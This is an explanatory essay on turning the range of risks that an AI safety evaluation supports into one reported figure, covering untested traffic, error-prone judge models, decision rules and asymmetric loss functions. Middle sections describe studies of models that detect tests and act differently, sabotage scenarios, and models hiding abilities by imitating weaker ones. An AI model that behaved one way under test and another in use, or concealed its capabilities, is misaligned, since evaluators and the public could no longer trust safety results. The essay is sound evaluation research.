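# Choosing one risk figure when an AI safety evaluation supports a range

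## What is being chosen when a range of risks is reduced to one figure?

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests that measure how often the system causes some harm, such as giving dangerous instructions or deleting a customer's data. People want to use it to learn the system's deployment risk, which is the share of real uses in which the system causes that harm. Tests often can't determine this number, because evaluators try only a selection of requests under conditions they create themselves, and the results may fit many values of deployment risk equally well. Somebody still has to put one value in a report, or approve a release as if they knew the true value.

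The reported figure is the single value chosen from the range. The test results limit which figures are defensible, but within those limits the choice depends on the consequences of mistakes and on how the person choosing handles what they don't know. Statisticians and economists have worked on similar problems since the 1930s, mostly for factory goods and medical treatments.

### An assistant with a tenth of its traffic untested

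Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions from the public. An evaluator tests the kinds of request that make up 90% of the assistant's traffic and finds a harmful answer in 1% of the tests. The evaluator did not test the kinds of request that make up the other 10%, perhaps rare languages or very long conversations, and knows nothing about them.

The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to deployment risk. The untested kinds contribute nothing if the assistant never fails on them, and 0.1 if it always does. Deployment risk is therefore between 0.009 and 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, or between 9,000 and 109,000 harmful uses in a million.

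This interval is the identified range, meaning all the values of deployment risk consistent with the evaluation results and the assumptions made. The example assumes only that, on the tested kinds of request, the assistant behaves in use as it did in the tests. That assumption can fail too, which is one of several reasons why real evaluations leave ranges. The calculation applies a general result about missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, splits a population into the part whose outcomes researchers observe and the part whose outcomes they don't, and lets the unobserved outcomes take any possible value. The resulting bound on a share is exactly as wide as the missing fraction of the population, which is 10% here, so the width is 0.1.

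An evaluator who reports 1%, as most people would be inclined to do at first, has chosen a figure very near the favourable end of the range, a hundredth of the way up from the bottom. This figure assumes that the assistant fails on the untested requests exactly as often as on the tested ones. Statisticians call this type of assumption "missing at random", and Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It looks doubtful for the assistant too. Evaluators may have skipped the rare requests because they were hard to test or because nobody thought of them, and neither reason suggests that the assistant handles them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the broader point that testing before release cannot anticipate every way in which a system will fail.

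Critics have long complained that bounds of this kind are too wide to be useful. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in their review of the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour. Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting errors were so large. Manski, who from 1989 onwards developed such bounds into a systematic theory called partial identification, argues instead that if well-supported assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should admit that they cannot conclude as much as they would like. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible.

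### More tests of the same kind leave the range as wide as before

The identified range differs from a confidence interval, which expresses sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from a finite number of tests and shrinks as evaluators add more. If the evaluator ran 10,000 tests and saw 100 failures, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate on the tested kinds of request would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. After a million more tests with the same failure rate, it would narrow to about 0.98% to 1.02%.

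The extra tests make the estimate of 0.009 much more precise, but they contain no information on the untested tenth of the traffic, so the gap between the lowest and highest possible deployment risk is still 0.1. A report that gave the failure rate as "1.00%, plus or minus 0.02%" would be accurate about the tests, but a reader who took that figure for the deployment risk could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

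The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalised this separation in 1949. He imagined that researchers had unlimited data and so knew the full probability distribution of their observations. Anything they still could not work out is a problem of identification, and in Manski's summary only better data can help with it. For the assistant, better data would mean tests on the neglected kinds of request. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code. It examines what can be learned from an agent's logs about its risk after a proposed change, and shows that when the logs omit a relevant detail, collecting more episodes does not fill the gap.

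In practice an evaluation has both problems at once, so the ends of the identified range are estimates. With 10,000 tests, sampling error makes each end of the assistant's range uncertain by about 0.002. The range is 0.1 wide, so it is reasonable to ignore this error here and treat the ends as known.

### Who needs a single figure

A developer needs a single risk figure whenever it has committed to a threshold. If the company has promised not to release an assistant with a deployment risk above 0.05, the range of 0.009 to 0.109 doesn't settle whether release would break that promise, but the company must still decide whether to release the assistant. Outside reviewers push developers towards such commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies AI companies publish, recommends thresholds where a policy offers only general descriptions.

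Evaluators are also under pressure to give a single number because readers of a summary want one. Regulators want to know what an evaluation tells them about risk. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on this, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes a suitable evaluation as one that provides information about the risk it is intended to assess, taking into account the context in which a developer deploys the model. Zhao and colleagues add insurers, certifiers and the courts that allocate liability. They argue that all of these need a stated loss before an agent acts, together with the evidence and the uncertainty. Even when the uncertainty is stated, an insurer has to charge a single premium.

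The person who decides often never sees the test data. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) describes an institutional separation between researchers, who observe data and publish conclusions, and planners, who have only those conclusions to work with. Planners then commonly choose whatever would be best if the published estimate were accurate. An evaluator who picks 0.01 over 0.1 may therefore unintentionally decide whether the assistant is released.

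The consequences depend on whether the reported figure is too low or too high. If the evaluator reports 0.009 and the truth is 0.109, the company prepares for 9,000 harmful uses in a million and gets 109,000, and people suffer harms that a better-informed decision might have prevented. If the evaluator reports 0.109 and the truth is 0.009, the company may withhold a useful product or pay for safeguards out of proportion to the danger. In a passage that Manski quotes, the philosopher Heather Douglas described the same two errors for dioxins. Studies that overstate the harm lead to overregulation, and studies that understate it lead to underregulation.

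These errors may not be equally bad, and the test results can't show how bad each one is. Scientific convention is a poor guide here. Medical trials usually cap the probability of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% and of wrongly rejecting one at 10 to 20%. Manski objects that statistical theory doesn't justify these limits and that they don't reflect how much patients lose from an error.

### Loss, regret and the rules for choosing

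The general theory of such choices comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of a factory inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what share of them is defective. The inspector would rather accept the batch if that share is below some cut-off, and reject it if the share is above. Deciding whether to release an AI system is closely similar. The important difference is that the assistant's evaluator could never settle the question with the existing tests, however long they ran, whereas Wald's inspector could settle it by examining every item and refrains only because of the expense.

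Loss measures how bad a report or an action is, given the true risk. In this example, every 0.01 of error in the reported figure adds one point of loss, whether the figure is too high or too low. Treating both directions equally is a simplification, and probably a bad one for safety. A report of 0.03 has a loss of 7.9 points if the assistant's true deployment risk is 0.109, and 2.1 points if it is 0.009.

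Any figure outside the range of 0.009 to 0.109 can be ruled out. Reporting 0.009 is closer to the truth than reporting 0.005, whichever value in the range is correct. Decision theorists say that 0.009 dominates 0.005, and they agree almost universally that nobody should pick a dominated option. The same reasoning excludes everything above 0.109. Within the range, no figure dominates any other, since each is the best possible report if it happens to be true. Decision rules differ in which of these figures they select.

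One approach starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities someone gives to the risk values before seeing the evaluation results. One evaluator might expect the assistant to fail on rare requests about as often as on common ones, which puts deployment risk near 0.01. Another might expect it to fail on three rare requests in ten, which puts the risk near 0.039, and the test results contradict neither expectation. The rule is to report the figure with the smallest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by how probable each risk value is thought to be. If someone thinks after the tests that the risk is either 0.009 or 0.109, with equal probability, then reporting 0.03 has an expected loss of 5 points, halfway between 2.1 and 7.9.

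Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot assume that prior probabilities exist, and that where they do exist, the experimenter seldom knows them. For those cases he thought it reasonable to use minimax loss, the rule that picks the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest. To apply it here, one compares the largest possible loss from reporting 0.03, which is 7.9 points, with the largest possible loss from every other report. Wald had proposed the principle as early as 1939. According to Giocoli's history of the period, *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he defended it only timidly, suggesting that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to do the experimenter as much damage as possible.

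The statistician Leonard Savage thought that this could be far too pessimistic. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he proposed judging each choice by what is now called regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best choice available had the true risk been known. If the assistant's true risk is 0.109, reporting 0.03 has a regret of the full 7.9 points, because reporting 0.109 would have had zero loss. The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

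For a bare report, then, regret and loss are the same number, so minimax loss and minimax regret pick the same figure. They can differ when the choice is whether to release the assistant. If the loss from releasing it is the harm it does minus the good, and the loss from holding it back is zero, minimax loss holds the assistant back whenever it would do more harm than good at a risk of 0.109, however much good it would do at 0.009. Minimax regret weighs the harm of releasing an assistant whose risk was really 0.109 against the good that users would miss if the company held back one whose risk was really 0.009. According to Giocoli, Savage also objected that in some cases no amount of experimentation would lead a person who follows minimax loss to act differently than in complete ignorance.

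Savage had suggested that worst-case rules suit groups whose members disagree about the probabilities, since a minimax choice conflicts least with anyone's opinion. A panel of evaluators arguing over the assistant's untested requests would fit that description. But by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure, and he turned to working with priors. Minimax regret came back into use partly through partial identification. Manski pointed out in 2000 that these rules were made for a decision maker who faces a range that unlimited data cannot narrow and who finds no prior credible. He holds that a choice among undominated options can be defended as reasonable by some stated criterion but cannot be shown to be optimal, so he does not claim that minimax regret finds the right answer.

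## Why do safety evaluations leave a range, and how wide is it?

The assistant's range comes from one gap in the evidence, the tenth of its traffic that nobody tested. Real evaluations usually have other gaps. Evaluators often rely on automated scoring, which makes mistakes, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A test also records only what a model did, which can be less than it is able to do. Researchers have worked out bounds for all of these gaps, and many of the bounds date from 2026. Some gaps are much easier to close than others.

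### Requests that nobody tested

The calculation behind the assistant's range works for any evaluation. If s is the share of traffic that evaluators tested and r is the failure rate they found there, then

s × r ≤ deployment risk ≤ s × r + (1 − s).

This is Manski's no-assumption bound. Its width is the untested share, 1 − s, whatever the results on the tested requests. If the assistant had passed every test, the range would run from 0 to 0.1 and be as wide as before. To halve the width, the evaluator would have to cover half of the untested requests, raising s from 0.90 to 0.95. Better statistical methods can't narrow the range, because the test results would have been the same whichever value in it were true.

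The size of the untested share depends on how finely the evaluator divides the traffic. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (conference paper, forthcoming February 2027), Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee sorted the runs of AI agents into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. They then measured the share of an agent's work that fell into groups where experts had labelled at least five successes and five failures. That share was 21% on average with 600 expert labels and about 80% with 4,800. An evaluator who treated the other groups as untested would have a range about 0.79 wide in the first case and 0.2 wide in the second. The range narrows because the extra labels bring more groups up to the minimum of five successes and five failures.

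The same paper gives a small example of how extrapolation can go wrong. There was no usable evidence for a fifth of an agent's work, so the agent's overall success rate could only be bounded between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from short runs gave 0.431, which is below even the lower bound, where the agent fails all of the missing fifth.

### Judges that make mistakes

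Reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model, known as a judge, flag the harmful ones. The share of answers it flags differs from the true failure rate for two reasons. The judge misses some harmful answers, and it raises false alarms over some harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate these to the flag rate as follows:

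flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate.

An evaluator who knew both error rates exactly could solve this for the true failure rate. In practice, evaluators know at best some limits on the error rates, which give a range for the failure rate.

Suppose the 1% in the assistant's evaluation was a flag rate, and the evaluator knows that the judge catches at least 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags at most 0.5% of harmless ones. The true failure rate is highest if the judge caught only 80% of harmful answers and raised no false alarms, which gives 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125. It is lowest if the judge caught every harmful answer and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones, which gives (0.01 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005), or about 0.005. The assistant therefore fails on between about 0.5% and 1.25% of the tested requests. With the untested tenth included, deployment risk lies between about 0.0045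 and 0.111. The width of the range has grown only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.107, but its lower end has halved.

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that for yes-or-no verdicts these two extremes are exactly the ends of the identified range, so it can't be narrowed without further information. They try the method on 1,000 model responses, 65% of which experts judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, catching 79.5% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagging 12.9% of the rest. Assuming only that GPT-4 catches at least 79.5% of toxic responses and wrongly flags at most 12.9% of the others puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in those limits widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Both ranges contain the experts' figure of 65%.

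Safety evaluations are harder than this because harmful answers are usually rare, which makes false alarms matter much more. If the assistant's judge might wrongly flag as many as 1% of harmless answers, the failure rate on the tested requests could be as low as zero, since false alarms could account for every flag. A judge with GPT-4's false-alarm rate in the toxicity data could not show that the assistant fails at all.

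Chen and colleagues show that the range stays at 0 to 1 if we assume only that the judge flags harmful answers at least as often as harmless ones, because a judge that flags at random also satisfies that assumption. Adding more judges doesn't automatically help, since language models share training data and may make the same mistakes. Recording which judges flagged each answer does help. When Chen and colleagues replaced that record with a count of votes from three models, the range in the toxicity example widened from 0.497–0.707 to 0.348–0.731.

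People have to check some of the answers to set credible limits on a judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to calculate an interval for each error rate. By default, each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. Narrow intervals are more likely to miss the true rates and so bias the result, while wide ones add little information. Checking takes more work when harms are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, people have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 harmful ones, and only those 100 help estimate how often the judge misses harm.

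Using only a few human labels causes sampling error, which more labels reduce. A judge's error rates may also differ between kinds of answer, which is harder to fix. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges scoring agents that browse the web. Among the shortest third of runs, the judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful ones, but among the longest third they recognised only 18% to 48%. Error rates measured on short runs would therefore be badly wrong for an agent that mostly produces long ones. In their own benchmark, which mixes real and simulated features, correcting the scores of four agents with a single pair of error rates left an error of up to 0.245. Having people check a random sample of each agent's own runs reduced the largest error to below 0.003.

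That last result suggests that evaluators can largely close this gap if they pay for the human labour, at least on requests they can test. The papers by Feng, Chen and Shen and their colleagues are all 2026 preprints, but the algebra of correcting for misclassification is decades old, and I don't expect it to change.

### Models that behave differently when tested

The assistant's range also depends on the assumption that the assistant handles the tested kinds of request the same way in use as in the tests. Without that assumption, the range runs from 0 to 1, because the test results would place no limit on what happens in use.

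The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons, as when a developer tests a self-driving car almost entirely on dry roads and sells it to someone who lives where it snows. It can also fail because a model detects signs that it is being tested and responds to them. The preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats both cases together because they look the same to an evaluator. If a model's behaviour can depend on such signs, good behaviour in tests shows only that it is one of the models that behave well under those conditions, and these models may behave quite differently elsewhere. Tests still find failures and narrow down how the model could behave under the conditions tested, so Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless.

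Another preprint puts a number on the problem. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a safe model and an unsafe one that give identical answers except when the input contains some trigger, which could be snow or a sign of real use. An evaluator draws test inputs at random, sees only the model's answers and estimates its deployment risk. Whatever method the evaluator uses, for at least one of the two models the average error is no smaller than

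(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Here m is the number of tests, ε is the largest share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and δ is the smallest share of real uses that contain it. L is the trigger's effect on the unsafe model. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, L is the difference between how often the model causes the harm with the trigger and how often it does without it.

Suppose a trigger appears in a tenth of real uses and one test input in 10,000, and always leads to harm in a model that is otherwise harmless. Then δ = 0.1, L = 1 and ε = 0.0001. With 1,000 tests the bound is 0.025 × 0.9999^1000, or about 0.023, which is two and a half times the risk that the tests found in the assistant. The bound is this large because 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of never including the trigger, and in that case the two models produce the same results.

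More tests reduce this bound, to about 0.009 at 10,000 tests and 0.001 at 30,000. To that extent the problem is sampling error, although reducing it takes many tests. If the trigger never appears in tests, ε is zero and the bound stays at 0.025 however many tests the evaluator runs. The uncertainty is then part of the identified range. The bound is also loose in that case, because the two possible risks are 0.1 apart and any single figure must miss one of them by at least 0.05.

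Suppose the evaluator concedes that a trigger might be present in 2% of all the assistant's uses, all of them among the tested kinds of request. If the assistant failed every time the trigger was present, the upper end of its range would rise from 0.109 to about 0.129. The 2% is hard to defend, because Srivastava's theorem only shows what follows from given values of δ and ε, and ordinary test results don't reveal either value.

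Researchers can at least check whether models are able to tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. To measure awareness, they counted how often a model brought up the possibility of a test unprompted. Another language model searched the transcripts for such remarks, and people reviewed what it found. The researchers also asked models directly, either by showing them two transcripts and asking which one came from an evaluation, or by asking at the end of a transcript whether it had been an evaluation.

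The institute used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as examples of real use, and reran the tasks from those records inside the simulation. Because the tasks were the same, comparing the two sets showed whether the simulated surroundings revealed the test.

On these ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the difference. The best model identified the evaluation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did considerably better on the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Without prompting, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never raised it, but the institute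 had no access to GPT-5's reasoning. None of the four models committed sabotage that the researchers could confirm.

These percentages can help show where the assumption of unchanged behaviour is plausible, but they aren't values of δ. According to Souly and colleagues, models that mention a test often go on to treat the scenario as real, and a model might also respond to a clue without mentioning it. The assumption looks reasonable for ordinary programming tasks and weaker for high-stakes ones, which are the tests people most want to rely on. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the researchers expected more capable models to recognise their scenarios more easily.

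### Abilities that the tests did not bring out

When a model fails to produce dangerous instructions in a test, the evaluator learns only that one prompt did not work on one occasion. Somebody with more patience or a better prompt may succeed. Tests therefore give a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes this as well known in AI evaluation and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024) on the point. If testers get a model to complete three of ten dangerous tasks, the share it could complete with the best possible prompting is between 0.3 and 1.

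More thorough testing can narrow the range only so far, according to Mahran's preprint from October 2026, although the range is usually blamed on testers not trying hard enough. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can has what it needs to answer exactly as a weaker model would, and no test of its behaviour could then expose it. Lowering the upper end of the range below 1 based on behaviour alone therefore requires assuming that the model isn't concealing anything. The argument shows that such concealment is possible but doesn't establish how often real models do it, although Mahran cites earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate the abilities of weaker ones.

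A hidden ability adds to deployment risk only in the uses that bring it out. Suppose that half a percent of the assistant's uses are requests of the tested kinds from people who are better than the testers at extracting harmful answers, and that these people always succeed. The upper end of the range then rises by about 0.005, to 0.114. To keep this addition small, an evaluator needs evidence about who will use the assistant and how determined they are, which capability tests don't provide.

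### Narrowing the range by assumption

An evaluator who finds 0.009 to 0.109 too wide to be useful can narrow it by assuming something about the untested requests. In the bound that Ameur and colleagues give, the evaluator can replace the extremes of 0 and 1 with any limits they are prepared to defend. A natural choice is to assume that the assistant fails on untested requests at most k times as often as on tested ones. With k = 5, the failure rate on untested requests is at most 5%, so the upper end falls to 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014 and the range becomes a twentieth as wide.

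| Assumption about the untested tenth | Deployment risk | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 to 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Fails at least as often as the tested part | 0.010 to 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Fails at most 20 times as often | 0.009 to 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Fails at most 5 times as often | 0.009 to 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Fails exactly as often | 0.010 | 0 |

The easiest assumption to defend is probably that untested requests are at least as risky as tested ones, since evaluators tend to skip what is hard to test. It barely narrows the range, because it raises the lower end by only 0.001 and doesn't change the upper end. Assuming that the two groups are equally risky reduces the range to a single figure, but this is the missing-at-random assumption, which Manski finds rarely credible.

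Choosing k = 5 is a compromise, and the evaluator cannot check it against the test results, which don't cover the untested requests. They could look at how much the failure rate varies among the kinds of request they did test. If the assistant failed three times as often on the worst kind as on average, 5 might seem a fair guess, although the untested requests could be unlike any of the tested ones. The web-agent judges give some reason for caution, because the share of successes they missed was four to five and a half times as high in the longest third of runs as in the shortest third. Those are errors by judges, not assistants, but if an assistant's failure rate varied as much with conversation length, k = 5 would leave little or no margin.

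A decision may not require such a strong assumption. In the earlier example, the company had promised not to release an assistant with a deployment risk above 0.05. Raising k by 1 adds 0.001 to the upper end of the range, so the whole range stays within that limit for any k up to 41. The company would only have to argue that the assistant fails on no more than 41% of the untested requests, which is much easier to believe than that it fails on no more than 5%. It makes sense to look for the weakest assumption that settles the decision before defending a stronger one.

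The other gaps involve similar trade-offs. For scoring, Ameur and colleagues show that if three judges make their errors independently, and each does better than chance, the true success rate can be calculated from their pattern of agreement, without any human labels. Real judges may not be independent. An earlier analysis that they cite found substantial dependence among three judges, two of which were built on the same underlying model. In a worked example with dependent judges, assuming independence gave a success rate of 0.502 when the true rate was 0.525. Allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597, which is wide but contains the true rate.

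Better data can also narrow the range, and more credibly than assuming a value of k. If the evaluator drew 300 requests at random from the neglected tenth and the assistant failed on none of them, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate there would be about 1%. The upper end of the range would then fall to about 0.010, which is lower than k = 5 brings it. But it is hard to get a random sample of requests that users have yet to send, which is one reason some developers simulate deployment before release. An evaluator with neither such a sample nor a defensible value of k is left with the full range of 0.009 to 0.109.

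## How can the costs of underestimating and overestimating risk be written down?

Any figure an evaluator picks between 0.009 and 0.109 will probably differ from the assistant's true deployment risk. The simple loss used so far treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which few people who work with dangerous products would accept. A better loss function has to specify how fast the loss grows with the size of the error, and how much larger it is for an error in one direction than for one of the same size in the other.

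### What each error costs

If the reported risk is too low, the company faces more harmful uses than it prepared for, perhaps with too few people reviewing conversations and no plan for compensating those harmed. It will probably also be slow to withdraw the assistant, because staff who expect few failures tend to treat the first complaints as isolated cases.

If the reported risk is too high, the company may withhold the assistant, overspend on safeguards or release a version that refuses harmless requests. Readers also stop believing the warnings. If an evaluator reports a risk of 0.109 for ten assistants and the risk for nine of them turns out to be near 0.01, developers have some reason to ignore the eleventh warning, which may be accurate.

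Manufacturers can make two similar errors when they decide whether to approve a production process. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, list product failures, warranty claims, recalls and broken contracts among the costs of approving a bad process. Rejecting a good one delays the launch and causes needless investigations. Most of these costs fall on the manufacturer, which can compare them in its own accounts. By contrast, the people harmed by the assistant may not be the ones who would miss it if it were withheld.

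### Is underestimation always the worse error?

The main argument for treating underestimation as worse is that harm is often irreversible and caution usually isn't. A company can hold back an assistant this year and release it next year, but it cannot undo an injury the assistant causes. Statisticians often use the example of a dam. If engineers overestimate the highest water level, they waste concrete, but if they underestimate it, the valley floods and harms people who had no say in the estimate.

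But caution can also do harm. Manski gives the example of a doctor who can either aggressively treat or monitor a patient at risk of an illness. Aggressive treatment prevents more illness but causes more side effects, and nobody can say which option is better without knowing how large each effect is. The same difficulty arises with an assistant that answers medical questions for people who can't easily see a doctor, because withholding it may also harm the health of some of them. An overestimate of risk can also last longer than an underestimate. Once an assistant is in use, incidents may reveal that its risk was underestimated, but if the company never releases it, there is no evidence from use to correct an overestimate.

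I think underestimating risk is clearly worse when the harm is severe and permanent, as when a model gives instructions for making a weapon. For a harm such as an occasional rude reply, overestimating could easily be the worse mistake. Even someone who believes underestimating is always worse has to decide whether it is twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

### Three loss functions

Let d be the true deployment risk minus the reported figure, in hundredths, so d is positive when the reported figure is too low. Let c be the cost ratio, which is the cost of underestimating risk by one unit divided by the cost of overestimating it by one unit.

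The simplest option is a linear loss with unequal slopes, which the economist Clive Granger studied in 1969:

loss = c × d if the report is too low, and −d if it is too high.

Each further hundredth of error adds the same loss as the one before. This fits harms that simply add up, where the ten-thousandth unexpected harmful answer does as much damage as the first.

The second option squares the error and keeps the unequal weights:

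loss = c × d² if the report is too low, and d² if it is too high.

An error five times as large is now 25 times as costly. That makes sense if a company can handle a small surprise with the staff and money it already has but would struggle with a large one.

A single formula covers both of these losses, and *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) applies it to forecasts of calls to call centres. The formula raises the size of the error to a chosen power, 1 for the linear loss and 2 for the squared loss, and multiplies the result by φ for underestimates and 1 − φ for overestimates. A cost ratio of 9 corresponds to φ = 0.9. Someone who wants to penalise large errors more heavily than the linear loss does, but less heavily than the squared loss does, could use a power of 1.5.

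The economist Hal Varian introduced the third option in the 1970s for assessing property, and Arnold Zellner later developed it further. Its name, linex, is short for linear-exponential:

loss = b × (exp(a × d) − a × d − 1).

Here exp is the exponential function, a sets how unequally underestimation and overestimation are penalized, and b sets the scale. When a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially with underestimation and roughly linearly with overestimation (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997, *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*). This loss function might suit a harm that could overwhelm the people responding to it, as when a hospital runs out of beds.

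The cost ratio in Linex depends on the size of the error. In the table, the ratio is 9 for errors of 0.05, which requires a = 0.638 and b = 6.0. In every column, an overestimate of 0.01 has a cost of one point.

| Reported figure | Linear | Squared | Linex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 too low | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 too low | 45 | 225 | 121 |
| 0.01 too high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 too high | 5 | 25 | 13.4 |

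With this version of linex, underestimating by 0.01 is only about one and a half times as bad as overestimating by 0.01. For still smaller errors, the two losses are almost equal, and Christoffersen and Diebold note that linex then behaves like ordinary squared loss. At 0.1, the largest possible error in the assistant's range, the loss is about 3,500 points for underestimating and about 32 for overestimating, a ratio of more than 100.

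The error size at which we set the ratio therefore matters a great deal. If we had set the ratio to 9 for errors of 0.01 instead, the loss from underestimating by 0.05 would be nearly 3.8 million points. An evaluator who uses linex should calculate the loss for the largest error that the range allows and check whether it is plausible.

All three functions depend only on the difference between the true risk and the report. Reporting 0.009 when the truth is 0.019 receives the same penalty as reporting 0.099 when the truth is 0.109, although the first report understates the risk by more than half and the second by less than a tenth. For this reason, some statisticians use losses based on the ratio of the two numbers. The formula can also change at an error other than zero. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) describes a general form with a threshold, which would let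 an evaluator treat small underestimates leniently and apply the heavier penalty only beyond the threshold.

I would start with the linear loss, because people can debate its one parameter without doing calculations. The squared and linex losses make sense only if there is reason to believe that large errors do disproportionate damage.

### Putting prices on the errors

The most direct way to find a cost ratio is to put a dollar figure on each error. Suppose the company hires enough people to review conversations for the number of harmful uses the report predicts. Review costs $10 for each predicted harmful use, and catching a harmful use prevents $100 of damage. If the prediction is one use too low, the company saves $10 but somebody suffers $100 of damage, a net cost of $90. If it is one use too high, the company wastes $10. The cost ratio is 90 / 10 = 9.

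These prices are invented, but the calculation shows how the ratio depends on them. If each harmful use did $1,000 of damage, the ratio would be 99. At $15 it would be 0.5, so overestimating would be the worse error, even though the safeguard would still be worth buying.

When the costs of errors aren't recorded, one can ask someone with experience to estimate them. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, asked an estate agent how much various errors in valuing a house would cost. An owner loses money if the valuation is too low, and the house may sell slowly or not at all if it is too high. Cain and Janssen fitted all three loss functions to the agent's answers. Overestimation was about 1.48 times as costly as underestimation with the linear loss and 1.44 times with the squared loss. With the linex loss, it was about 1.15 times as costly for an error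 of $10,000 and twice as costly for an error of $50,000.

The linear and squared losses gave nearly the same ratio, which is mildly reassuring, although the evidence comes from one agent talking about one local market. The agent could also draw on houses that had sold badly, and nobody has comparable experience of the rarest and worst harms from AI. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) reviews how people have chosen the linex parameter, including by asking experts and by fixing in advance values that seemed reasonable. These choices made sense in their own settings, but they don't show what value to use elsewhere.

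Pricing errors works best where the benefits are already measured in money. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) reanalysed 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, measuring benefits by how much households consumed. It calculated the most that a second study of each programme would be worth, given what a wrong decision could cost. For a $10 million programme, the median was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000. The calculation gives both errors equal weight, so it doesn't provide a cost ratio, but the results show how much the stakes can differ between programmes of the same type. That is a reason not to use one AI system's ratio for another.

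### Reading the ratio from a stated policy

An organisation may already have a policy that implies a ratio. Jiang and Yang consider a manufacturer that pays one fixed cost whenever it approves a bad process and another whenever it rejects a good one. If approving a bad process costs λ times as much, expected cost is lowest when the manufacturer approves only if the probability that the process is bad is at most

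1 / (1 + λ).

The formula also works backwards. A company that releases an assistant only when it is at least 90% sure that deployment risk is below its limit accepts up to a 10% chance of being wrong, which implies a ratio of 9. Requiring 95% certainty implies a ratio of 19, and 99% implies 99.

These ratios aren't quite the cost ratio defined above, because they ignore the size of each mistake. An assistant barely over the limit counts as much as one ten times over it. Also, whoever wrote "95%" into the policy may have chosen it out of habit, without thinking about costs.

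### What the usual significance tests imply

That habit comes from statistical testing. A 5% one-sided test, which medical trials usually use, caps the chance of wrongly adopting a new option at 5%. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) calculated how much more a person would have to dislike wrongly adopting an option than wrongly rejecting it for such tests to make sense.

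Tetenov separated regret into two kinds. Type I regret is the average welfare lost by adopting an inferior new option, and Type II regret is the average welfare lost by rejecting a superior one. Each is the probability of the mistake multiplied by the size of the difference between the options. His rule multiplies the largest possible Type I regret by a weight K, compares the result with the largest possible Type II regret, and sets the standard of evidence to minimize the larger of the two. In a review of this work in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) reports that when estimates are normally distributed, a 5% test corresponds to a K of about 102 and a 1% test to about 970.

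With a 5% test, the largest Type I regret is about 0.0082 times the standard error of the estimate, and the largest Type II regret is about 0.84 times the standard error. The second is about 102 times the first, so the two are equal only if Type I regret is given a weight of 102.

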